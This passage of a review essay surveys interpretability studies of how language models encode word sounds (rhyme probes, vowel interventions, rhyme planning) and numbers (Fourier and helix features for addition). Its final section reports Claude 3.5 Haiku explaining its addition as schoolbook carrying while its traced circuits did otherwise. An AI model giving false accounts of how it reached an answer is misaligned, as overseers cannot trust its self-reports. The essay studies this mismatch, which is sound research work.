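| BERT | 110 million | 71.0% | 0.265 | 0.073 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2% | 0.629 | 0.188 |
| GPT-neo | 2.7 billion | 72.4% | 0.662 | 0.147 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 80.8% | 0.582 | 0.315 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 80.7% | 0.661 | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 79.8% | 0.713 | 0.394 |
| Random vectors | | 51.7% | 0.001 | −0.043 |

Each figure comes from the best of the six layers Liao and Shi report. They write that Mistral is the best model for transcription, but Llama 3.1 is clearly ahead in their results.

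Probes on the three largest models reach about 80% on rhyme, but the roughly 50% scored with random vectors is too low a baseline. In the Llama and Mistral models, the input layer's vector at the last position is just the embedding of the last token, which belongs to the second word. This vector contains nothing about the first word, so it cannot show whether the two rhyme, yet probes on it scored 64.5% for Mistral, 71.4% for Llama 3 and 72.5% for Llama 3.1.

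The second words of the rhyming pairs must therefore differ recognisably from those of the non-rhyming pairs. Perhaps some words appear in several pairs, or some endings are more common among the rhymes. Random vectors remove this clue along with everything else, so the control cannot detect it. Relative to the input layer, information about both words adds about 7 points for Llama 3.1, 9 for Llama 3 and 16 for Mistral. Each test set had only 80 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by more than a point.

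The other two tasks use R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a guesser who always gives the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the true number, *ŷ* the probe's prediction and *ȳ* the average true number. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does only as well as always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. This measure suits syllable counts because predicting three syllables for a two-syllable word is a smaller mistake than predicting five.

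Predicting phonemes as numbers does not suit transcription. Liao and Shi numbered the 39 phonemes in the CMU dictionary and had the probe predict eight numbers per word, with zeros filling up short words. If the numbers follow alphabetical order, *cat* (K AE T) becomes 20, 2, 31, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Confusing B (7) with the similar sound P (27) is then an error of 20, while confusing B with the vowel AY (6) is an error of only 1. If B and P are equally likely, the probe's best prediction is 17, which stands for the vowel in *bit*. Any other numbering creates similar problems.

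The zeros also distort the score, because a probe that can tell only how long a word is can get a positive R² by predicting low numbers in the last places of short words. A score of 0.394 therefore cannot be converted into a share of phonemes the probe got right, or compared with McLaughlin and colleagues' 96%. Liao and Shi acknowledge that a method built for sequences would fit the task better, but they chose a simple probe because a more complex one might learn pronunciation on its own or overfit such a small set of words.

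In all three of the largest models, the best scores came from layers between 20% and 60% of the way through. Llama 3.1's syllable score fell from 0.713 to 0.616 by the last layer, and its transcription score fell from 0.394 to 0.189. Scores at the input are low partly because of the method, since the last token of a long word contains no information about the earlier pieces until attention heads copy it over. The decline near the end is consistent with the role of late layers, which prepare the next token. After a bare word, that token usually has little to do with how the word sounds. Liao and Shi infer that tests based on prompting may underestimate what models have learned about sounds.

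### What tokenization changes

Liao and Shi then asked whether how a tokenizer splits words affects what a probe can read. They inserted slashes between letters, so that *boy* became *b/o/y*, which forces the tokenizer to give the model one letter at a time. The best rhyme score rose in every model, from 66.2% to 79.1% in GPT-2, from 79.8% to 85.1% in Llama 3.1, and from 80.8% to 82.7% in Mistral. Commas and full stops worked about as well in the four models tested. Google's ByT5, which reads text byte by byte, reached 81.0% without separators, although it has only 580 million parameters.

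Liao and Shi conclude that ordinary tokens are too coarse for a model to capture fine details of sound. But the gain from adding slashes could also come from spelling, because the slashes give the model letters that it would otherwise have to recall. Letters help in working out a rhyme, so a probe's results could improve even if the model doesn't represent sound any better. When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhyme, adding slashes did not reliably improve the answers.

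Their other experiment concerns syllables. Tokenizers choose their pieces by how often strings of letters occur, so the cuts often fall in the middle of a syllable. Liao and Shi measure the mismatch with what they call the syllabification–tokenization alignment distance, or STAD. A word with *n* + 1 letters has *n* gaps between letters. For each gap, let *b* be 1 if the tokenizer cuts there and 0 if not, and let *c* be 1 if a syllable ends there and 0 if not. STAD is the share of gaps where the two disagree:

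STAD = (|*b*₁ − *c*₁| + … + |*bₙ* − *cₙ*|) / *n*

For *musical*, with its seven letters and six gaps, the syllables *mu-si-cal* and Llama 3's tokens *mus* and *ical* compare as follows:

| Gap after | m | u | s | i | c | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syllable boundary (*c*) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token boundary (*b*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

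Three of the six gaps disagree, so STAD is 3/6 = 0.5. If the tokenizer had kept *musical* whole, only the gaps at the two syllable boundaries would disagree. STAD would then be 2/6, or about 0.33, so by this measure one misplaced cut is worse than no cut.

For each model, Liao and Shi compared 1,000 aligned words (a STAD of 0) with 1,000 misaligned ones (a STAD above 0.25). Probes generally did better on the aligned words. Llama 3.1's best syllable score was 0.939 on aligned words and 0.789 on misaligned ones. The difference was much smaller for transcription, 0.387 against 0.349, and BERT and Mistral showed no clear pattern.

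The syllable result can be explained without any knowledge of sound. When every token is exactly one syllable, a probe can get the number of syllables by counting tokens. BERT is a clear example because it adds a code for each token's position to the token's embedding, so the position of the last token gives the token count. On aligned words, a probe on BERT's input layer scored 0.999, before any layer had processed the word. On the ordinary word list, BERT's best layer scored only 0.265.

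Counting tokens may also contribute to the transcription result, because a probe can score higher on that measure by predicting a word's length. Liao and Shi also found that models answered questions about syllables and transcriptions considerably better for aligned words, a result that does not depend on a probe. But aligned words may be easier for other reasons. Liao and Shi describe most of their analysis as correlational, and found that misaligned words tend to have more relatives in other languages, such as Czech *muzikál* and Swedish *musikal* for *musical*. They suggest that these varied spellings lead tokenizers to split such words in odd places.

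### Sounds without an alphabet

Testing models on Chinese reduces the influence of spelling because the characters have no letters to sound out, though some contain a component that hints at their pronunciation. A Mandarin syllable consists of an initial consonant (which may be missing), a final such as *ai* or *ao*, and a tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes *bái* ("white") from *bài* ("bow"). Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) probed Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models for all three in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*.

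They used 2,300 characters that have only one reading, reduced each vector to 32 numbers to limit what the probe could fit, and always tested on characters left out of training. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best scores were 0.736 for 22 classes of initials, 0.667 for 31 finals and 0.695 for the four tones. Shuffling the labels lowered the score by 0.708 for initials and 0.482 for tones. (They give 0.708 for finals too, which does not fit with a score of 0.667.)

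These results give stronger evidence than the English studies that text-only models encode how words sound. The probes succeeded on characters they had not been trained on, in a script where a character's appearance reveals little about its pronunciation, and they had far too few weights to memorise the training set. Sound components may still help the probes a little. A model that has learned that 包, 抱 and 胞 share a component could represent them similarly, and all three are pronounced *bao*, though not all with the same tone.

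Initials and finals were much easier to decode in later layers than in the embeddings, especially when the prompt mentioned pronunciation. In the 3-billion-parameter model, initials were easiest to decode in layer 33 of 36, far later than Liao and Shi's results would suggest. The prompts may explain the difference. After "the pronunciation of this character:" and a character, the next token is likely to spell out a sound, so information about pronunciation remains useful through the final layers.

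Tone was already easy to decode from the embeddings, and later layers added little. Yet the models could barely use it to tell characters apart. Ji and colleagues gave them pairs of sentences, each stating that two characters sound exactly the same, and checked whether a model assigned the true sentence a higher probability than the false one. When the characters in the false sentence differed only in tone, text-only Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters were right 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, scored 72.7% on these items and above 90% on every other kind of item.

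This result resembles the hypothetical model that represents a word's vowel but still gets the rhyme wrong, though here the sentence test is harder than the probe. The probe reads the tone of one character, whereas the sentence requires comparing two, and Ji and colleagues suggest that this comparison may be the difficult part. The models also favoured sentences with more common characters, regardless of their sound.

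### How far the controls answer the objections

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe has found something in the model or has just learned the task. Testing a probe on new words shows whether it has only memorised its training words. Liao and Shi ran this test, as did Ji and colleagues, but McLaughlin and colleagues do not rule out memorisation.

Liao and Shi also trained probes on random labels for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. The probes did no better than chance, and Liao and Shi concluded that they cannot memorise. The result does not support that conclusion, because the probes were tested on new words, whose random labels cannot be predicted however many training labels a probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang's control could detect memorisation because the same words appeared in both training and testing. With new words, random labels mainly show chance performance and whether the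 test itself has a flaw. The shuffled labels in the Chinese study have the same limitation.

Researchers also disagree about what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe should be penalised for memorising well, and argues that a linear probe's failure may mean only that the information is harder to extract. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on the random labels dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the model's vectors as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not neatly remove the probe's contribution.

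A probe can also learn a rule that works on new words without finding any representation of sound. If the vectors encode letters, the probe may learn from its training words that *ck* and *k* go with /k/, then apply this to new words. Controls with random vectors or random labels cannot rule this out. The rhyme pairs with differently spelled endings and the Chinese characters make it less likely. The Chinese evidence is stronger because the rhyme pairs contain other clues.

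Controls of this kind don't show whether the model uses what the probe finds, because they don't involve the model's output. Belinkov attributes this problem to the method itself, since researchers train the probe separately and ignore the task the model was built for. The studies he reviews have mixed results. In one, the properties that were easiest to extract tended to be the ones the model's predictions followed. In another, the vectors with the best probe scores were not the ones that mattered most when the researchers trained the model further on the same task.

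## Changing internal states to see whether the model uses them

A probe reads a model's vectors without changing the model's computation. In an intervention, the researcher changes a vector partway through a forward pass, lets the rest of the pass run as usual, and compares the result with the model's normal answer.

Interventions differ in how much they change. Adding one vector to an embedding is a narrow change, while copying everything a component produced for another word is a broad one, because it transfers spelling and meaning along with sound. A broad change is more likely to affect the relevant information wherever the model stores it, but if the answer changes, it is harder to tell what caused it.

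### Replacing one vowel with another

The vowel swap in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in which McLaughlin and colleagues added *c*(μ − ξ) to the embedding *E* of *leet*, is a narrow change. Here ξ is the probe's vector for /iː/ and μ its vector for /ɛ/. The probe scores a vowel by multiplying its vector with the embedding, so the swap changes the two scores as follows:

score for /ɛ/ = μ · *E* + *c*(|μ|² − μ · ξ)

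score for /iː/ = ξ · *E* − *c*(|ξ|² − μ · ξ)

If μ and ξ have the same length and point in different directions, the first score rises and the second falls as *c* grows. This follows from arithmetic and would happen even if the model used neither direction. The evidence that the model uses them is the change in the rhymes it suggests.

When McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the /o/ of *store* with /ɛ/, however, small values of *c* produced words with /i/, a vowel they had not added. The same thing happened with other words containing /o/. The same arithmetic may partly explain this. The score of a third vowel with vector ν changes by *c*(ν · μ − ν · ξ), so it rises if ν resembles μ more than ξ. Speakers make /i/ and /ɛ/ with the tongue forward and /o/ with the tongue back, so if the model's vectors reflect this, the swap would raise the score of /i/ too. That doesn't explain why /i/ appeared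 before /ɛ/.

Spelling could also explain the whole result. In English, /iː/ is often spelled *ee* and /ɛ/ is often spelled with a single *e*. The probe's vectors probably reflect some of this, so the swap might amount to turning *leet* into *let*. Testing whether the altered model produces *debt* and *threat* as readily as *bet* would help check this. McLaughlin and colleagues do not sort the model's suggestions by spelling, report a success rate over many words, or try adding vectors of the same length that are unrelated to vowels.

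### Tracing the sound to the answer

McLaughlin and colleagues used activation patching to find what carries information about a word's sound to the colon, where the model predicts the rhyme. This method takes three runs of the model.

1. Run the prompt with *clean*, for which the top prediction is *keen*, and save the output of every component.
2. Run the same prompt with *track*, for which the top prediction is *back*.
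3. Run the *track* prompt again, but replace the output of one component with what it produced for *clean*.

Let *D* be the logit of *keen* minus the logit of *back*. The usual way to express the effect of the replacement is

effect = (*D*patched − *D*track) / (*D*clean − *D*track)

A component scores 0 if it has no influence and 1 if it alone fully turns the answer for *track* into the answer for *clean*. McLaughlin and colleagues tested every attention head and the components that transform each position separately. They used only pairs of words with no rhyme in common.

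Head 13 in layer 12 had an average effect of 0.48, while the next highest value was 0.19 and the mean was 0.002. Suppose *D* is 6 for *clean* and −6 for *track*. An effect of 0.48 would raise *D* from −6 to −0.24, so the model would rate *keen* and *back* almost equally even though the prompt still contains *track*.

McLaughlin and colleagues call this a "phoneme mover head". To see what it moves, they used the logit lens, which treats the head's output as the model's final hidden state and compares it with the stored vector for each token. Some of the best matches were tokens in other scripts. *Plush* matched an Arabic token for the sound "sh", *clean* matched a Hindi token pronounced "een", and *grab* matched a Japanese token pronounced "bu".

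These tokens share no letters with the English words, so a head that copied only spelling would be unlikely to favour them. They are therefore better evidence than the vowel swap that the head uses sound. But they are individual examples, not a count of how often this happens. People also often write Hindi and Japanese in Latin letters, so the model could have linked the Hindi token to the letters *een* as well as to the sound.

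### Switching off three heads

Patching shows that a component can change the answer. To test whether the model needs that component, researchers use ablation, which means switching it off. Two heads in layer 14 attend to the same positions as head 13. When McLaughlin and colleagues set the outputs of all three to zero, the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token. It wrote a first token, typically one letter, and then a second that completed the word. For *plush* it might write *l* and then *ush*. Only some of these answers rhymed. With any one of the three heads left on, the model rhymed as usual.

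Head 13 is therefore dispensable, even though it had by far the largest effect in the patching experiment. A researcher who switched off only that head could have concluded that it plays no part in rhyme, which is the kind of mistake Hu and colleagues warn about. The failure is unlikely to come from general disturbance to the model, since switching off two heads did no comparable harm.

The three heads probably share a source of information. McLaughlin and colleagues measured how strongly each head's inputs line up with the outputs of earlier heads, and the values were nearly identical for all three, which they take as a sign of a common channel. They also checked one hundred runs by hand, and the model never produced a correct rhyme when head 13's output favoured the wrong sounds. A shared source would fit this result, since whatever caused head 13's error probably affected the other two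 heads.

The two-token answers may come from a different route, based on spelling. *Lush* rhymes with *plush*, but a model could find it without any information about sound, by copying *ush* and changing the letters in front. The same method applied to *tough* would give *cough*, which doesn't rhyme. A spelling route would explain the mixed success, but McLaughlin and colleagues don't list the failures, so readers can't check whether the errors follow this pattern.

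### A map of the model's vowels

The IPA vowel chart arranges vowels by how speakers make them. Front vowels such as /i/ are on the left and back vowels such as /u/ on the right, with close vowels (made with the mouth nearly shut) at the top and open ones at the bottom. McLaughlin and colleagues drew a similar chart for Llama by plotting the probe's vowel vectors along the two directions in which head 13's output varies most.

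Front vowels tended to have positive values on both directions, central vowels had values near zero, and back vowels had negative values. Among vowels with the same tongue position, the more open ones had higher values on the second direction. Two vowels were out of place. /a/ is an open front vowel but was at the close end of the row, and /ɪ/, the vowel of *bit*, was further out than its tongue position would suggest. McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that diphthongs, vowels that glide from one position to another, are responsible. In many transcriptions of English, /a/ occurs mainly as the first half of the vowels in *night* and *house*, so a text-trained model might place it according to the sounds that usually appear with it.

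Drawing the map took a good deal of interpretation. McLaughlin and colleagues started from a plot of the probe's vectors and rearranged the vowels into the layout of an IPA chart, keeping vowels in a line if they had fallen on a line in the plot. They then plotted the head's outputs for 2,000 words with one vowel each, multiplying the coordinates by 25 and adding 8 so that the points would fall around the probe's vectors. Applying the same scaling and shift to every point could not make a whole set of unrelated clusters match, so the head's outputs and the probe's vectors seem to share an arrangement. The resemblance to the human chart is less certain because it was judged by eye, with no measure of fit.

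The map also does not show that the model uses these positions. The *store* experiment comes closest to testing this, but its result does not follow from the human chart. On that chart, a straight line from /o/ to /ɛ/ runs through the central vowels, far from /i/.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model writing rhyming verse might compose a line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it might choose the rhyme first and write the line to end on it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

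Single neurons in a model respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the components of Claude that process each position separately. The transcoder uses 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, such as texts containing the word *rabbit*. For a given prompt, they replace the original neurons with these features, add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and keep the original attention patterns fixed. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the final logits. This gives a network of influences called an attribution graph, which they trim and group by hand. Because the graph describes an imitation of Claude, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by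 changing features in Claude itself.

In the main example, the prompt contained the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led from *rabbit* back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for rhymes with the sound of *it* activated features for *rabbit* and *habit* before Claude had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the *rabbit* and *habit* features and added one for *green*, trying each position in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. The *rabbit* features also affected the middle of the line by promoting comparison phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote a transition that suited *habit*.

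In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for *rabbit* or *green* made Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not plan, or the transcoder may lack the right features. They also estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes.

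We can learn little about pronunciation from the 70% figure. After a line ending in *light*, the *green* feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme. One of the published successes for *rabbit* ends in *hare*, so these features seem to represent a meaning as much as a word. The earlier step, from rhyme features to candidate words, is the part of the result that concerns sound. Lindsey and colleagues tested that step too, and found that suppressing rhyme features and adding others at the newline strongly affected the final word.

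Their method also cannot explain why attention heads attend where they do, because it takes the attention patterns as given. For example, it would not show why a phoneme mover head attends to the right word.

### Rhyme planning in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have turned to open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn rhymes with *sick* into rhymes with *pain*, they averaged a model's hidden state at one position over 85 first lines of each kind and computed

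*s* = 1.5 × (average for *pain* lines − average for *sick* lines)

They then added *s* at the same position in new lines that rhyme with *sick*, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with *pain*. Adding *s* at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Except in the models that were weakest at rhyming, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the normal one. Adding *s* at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

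Success at the last word shows that the model uses what it stores there, but not that it plans ahead. A model that looked back at *sick* only when it reached the end of the next line would be just as easy to redirect. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between by removing the last word of the second line and having the model fill the gap without the first line. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

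In Gemma 2 9B, much of the steering effect passed through two attention heads. Copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the change in logits across four examples. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, and they affect the output mostly near the end of the second line. They look like larger versions of Llama's phoneme mover head.

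Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical about planning. (Ameisen is also one of Lindsey's co-authors.) They applied a version of the tracing method to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found features for parts of a rhyme, such as the vowel and the final consonant of *stayed*, that respond to several spellings of the same sound. When they reversed a couplet's rhyme features at the end of its first line and amplified those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this intervention, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time.

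Steering did not make the words before the rhyme lead up to it any better. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from steered and unsteered lines and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme, and it succeeded equally often. In the circuits they traced, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active partway through the line, and attention then retrieves the rhyme from the previous line.

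Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it even in their largest model. Much of this disagreement may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word. The steering could supply the rhyme by itself, which would hide a small contribution from the earlier words in the line. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, but a short stock phrase could also pass their test, since *rain* is a likely word after "sun and". Hanna and Ameisen also found some preparation of this kind in a minority of couplets, where a feature for a particular word was active in Qwen3 14B before the model wrote a phrase such as "in the night". On this evidence, open models of this size prepare for a rhyme over the last few words rather than the whole line.

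The newline result has been the hardest to reproduce. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then corrected the claim. Changing features worked only at the last token before the rhyme word, not the newline, and a change at that token acts almost directly on the next prediction. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin tested the newline itself. Adding the direction for *around* there made Gemma begin the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. One such line was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the rhyme the poem required.

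That experiment could have failed because it used the wrong features, so Jacopin also tried patching, which doesn't require choosing features. For each poem, Jacopin made a second version that differed only in the last word of the third line, then copied the entire hidden state at its newline, in every layer, into the first version. The fourth line rhymed with the second version's word in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance. The two versions' newline states differed, so they held some trace of the rhyme word, but Gemma made almost no use of it for the rhyme. Jacopin reports the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because Claude is far larger and the patching test covered only one model.

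That test could not include Llama 3.2 1B because it rhymed in at most 8% of the lines. In the earlier paper, Jacopin applied the logit lens to this model's hidden states and found rhyme words among the predictions in its middle layers, but they disappeared by the last layer. Jacopin first attributed this to the model's small number of layers, but now calls that a hypothesis because it rests on a comparison of two models. The instruction-tuned version does produce rhymes when McLaughlin and colleagues ask for them, so the extra training or the wording of the prompt may matter as much as the number of layers.

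### Beyond requests for a rhyme

All of these rhyme experiments either asked for a rhyme or supplied verse that needed one. None changed a word's vowel inside the model and then asked whether two words rhyme, which is the question that ChatGPT and Copilot got wrong. A model could use its vowel vectors to produce rhymes and still answer that question from spelling. To test this, researchers could give *tough* the vowel of *cough* inside a model and check whether its answer about whether the two words rhyme changes.

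The vowel swap edits one embedding at a time, so McLaughlin and colleagues used words with a single token and a single vowel. A word split into several tokens, such as *musical*, has no single embedding to edit. Their detailed account of vowels comes from one model with about a billion parameters, and the rhymes in all these studies are English. Chinese would allow a better test, because spelling could not easily explain the result. Ji and colleagues have already decoded tone from the embeddings of Chinese characters, and replacing one tone's vector with another's would test whether a model's answers depend on it.

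## Number patterns that models compute but do not report

Tokenizers hide digits much as they hide letters. Llama 3.1 8B receives every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so nothing in its input for *36* shows that the number ends in 6 or comes after 35. The model has to learn both from text. Language models also learn to arrange numbers in repeating patterns that few texts describe, and they use these patterns to add. The patterns usually affect the answer, whereas what models had learned about vowels did not affect the failed rhymes. However, a model can give an incorrect description of how it added.

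### A line and four circles

Fourier analysis breaks a sequence into waves that repeat at fixed intervals, called periods. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied it to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with period 10 has the same value for 6, 16 and 36.

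Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, built a formula from such waves for three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. If *h*(*a*) is the hidden state at the token for the number *a*, then

*h*(*a*) ≈ *a* × *m* + Σ [cos(2π*a*/*T*) × *u*ₜ + sin(2π*a*/*T*) × *v*ₜ]

The sum runs over the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The vectors *m*, *u*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the same for every number and are fitted to the model's hidden states. The first term grows steadily with *a*, so it encodes magnitude along a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair places *a* on a circle, where adding *T* leads back to the same point. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call their version with four circles a generalised helix.

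The researchers took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in the Fourier analysis. They added 100 because the wave with that period was also large and because people count in tens. The peak at 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but vanished with 361, though later tests showed that GPT-J does use a period of 2.

A peak alone is weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about remainders. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports such peaks in many kinds of language model, but a linear classifier can tell the remainders apart in only some of these models.

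The patterns come from ordinary text, not from practice at addition. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on addition problems, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. The same network trained only on addition, starting from random weights, reached 94.4%. It developed no such waves, and its answers were often off by one. The effect was larger in GPT-2 small, which reached 54.0% when trained from scratch. When the researchers started it with number embeddings from a model trained on text and random values for everything else, it reached 100% in all five attempts.

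### Working out 36 + 59

On the period-10 circle, each number is a tenth of a turn past the one before it. Counting to 36 takes 3.6 turns, which ends at 6/10 of a turn, and 59 ends at 9/10. Adding these positions gives 15/10, or one full turn plus 5/10. The full turn doesn't change the position, so the sum sits at 5/10 and must end in 5. The other circles work the same way.

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Meaning |
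| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Ends in 95 |

A model needs the other circles because it cannot read the period-100 circle exactly. On that circle, 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise makes them hard to distinguish. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle and on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. Nearby numbers are also hard to distinguish on the straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers along it. The line fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

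A rough estimate of the sum is enough once the final digit is known. If the estimate is 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. The method needs no carrying, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

An estimate of 88, however, would select 85, so this method should produce errors of exactly ten. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the number was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the low answers were no more common when the final digits added up to more than ten, which suggests that GPT-J was not simply forgetting to carry. They trace the errors to the last stage, where GPT-J's scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and below the right answer also score highly.

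In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found similar errors in closed models. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added wrongly, their answers were always off by a multiple of ten. This is only indirect evidence that those models use the same patterns, since schoolbook addition with a mistake in the tens column can produce the same errors.

### Removing and replacing the patterns

Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the waves by filtering out either the slow ones, which carry magnitude, or the fast ones, which have periods of about ten or less. They did this separately for the attention heads and for the MLP layers, the components that transform the vector at each position. Without filtering, the model got 99.7% of sums right.

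| Waves removed | From attention heads | From MLP layers | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The kinds of errors are more informative than the accuracies. Removing slow waves from the MLP layers made answers off by 10, 50 or 100 but left the final digit right. Removing fast waves from the attention heads made answers off by less than 6. General damage to the model would not separate large errors from small ones so neatly.

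Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum such as 20 + 59, replaced the hidden state at the first number with the one for 36, and measured how much the logit of 95 rose. Copying the real hidden state raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting the helix formula's approximation of that state raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Using the nine directions along which the hidden states vary most raised it by 6.13, although this method did not restrict the states to circles or any other shape. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula does not fit just any data.

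So for addition, the formula captures most of what GPT-J uses about the first number. Deleting the helix from the hidden state also hurt performance about as much as deleting the whole state. The formula did less well on other tasks. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, the formula raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real state and 6.65 for the nine directions. GPT-J must therefore also represent numbers in ways the helix leaves out.

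Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the answer. The behavior of individual neurons fits this account fairly well. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values from a formula similar to the helix formula and switched off the rest, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

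How a model combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum remains unexplained. Adding two vectors does not add their angles. That requires multiplication, as in the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes these products. The helix for the sum also accounted for less of the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition (98.0%, against 80.5% for GPT-J). Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama also uses other methods.

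Models that split numbers into digits have no single token for 36, so they must also work differently. Still, in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), altering the circuit for one digit position, such as the hundreds, mostly changed only that digit of the sum.

### Claude's account of its own sum

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the attribution graphs they had used for rhyme. They found two parallel routes. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes favour 95.

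Like GPT-J, Claude separates magnitude from the final digit, but it seems to get the final digit from a memorised table of one-digit sums rather than a rotation. This difference may partly reflect the methods used to study the two models. The tracing method can describe a computation only in terms of features, and a set of features that each respond to one pair of digits could approximate a smooth rotation.

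The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that never mentions addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does. Claude therefore uses the feature to work out the year.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features, including the estimate of the sum, which is unnecessary when carrying.

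Claude's answer of 95 was correct, and the interventions show that features of this kind affect what Claude writes. Its explanation describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, and the first step resembles the table lookup for 6 and 9. But the explanation is false as an account of how Claude computed 95.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. Nearly all of the many explanations of addition in training text describe the schoolbook method, so a model that predicts text well learns to write such explanations. The circuits that add formed through a different process, in which training rewarded whatever produced the right next token, and Claude never needed to make its explanations match those circuits.

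Claude may not store a description of its method anywhere. The researchers assembled their description by comparing many features across many sums. A probe could presumably read from a hidden state that the sum ends in 5, but Claude could use two routes without any vector encoding that it did. Its false account is therefore weak evidence that it has hidden knowledge of the method. People likewise recognise a face without being able to say how their brains did it.

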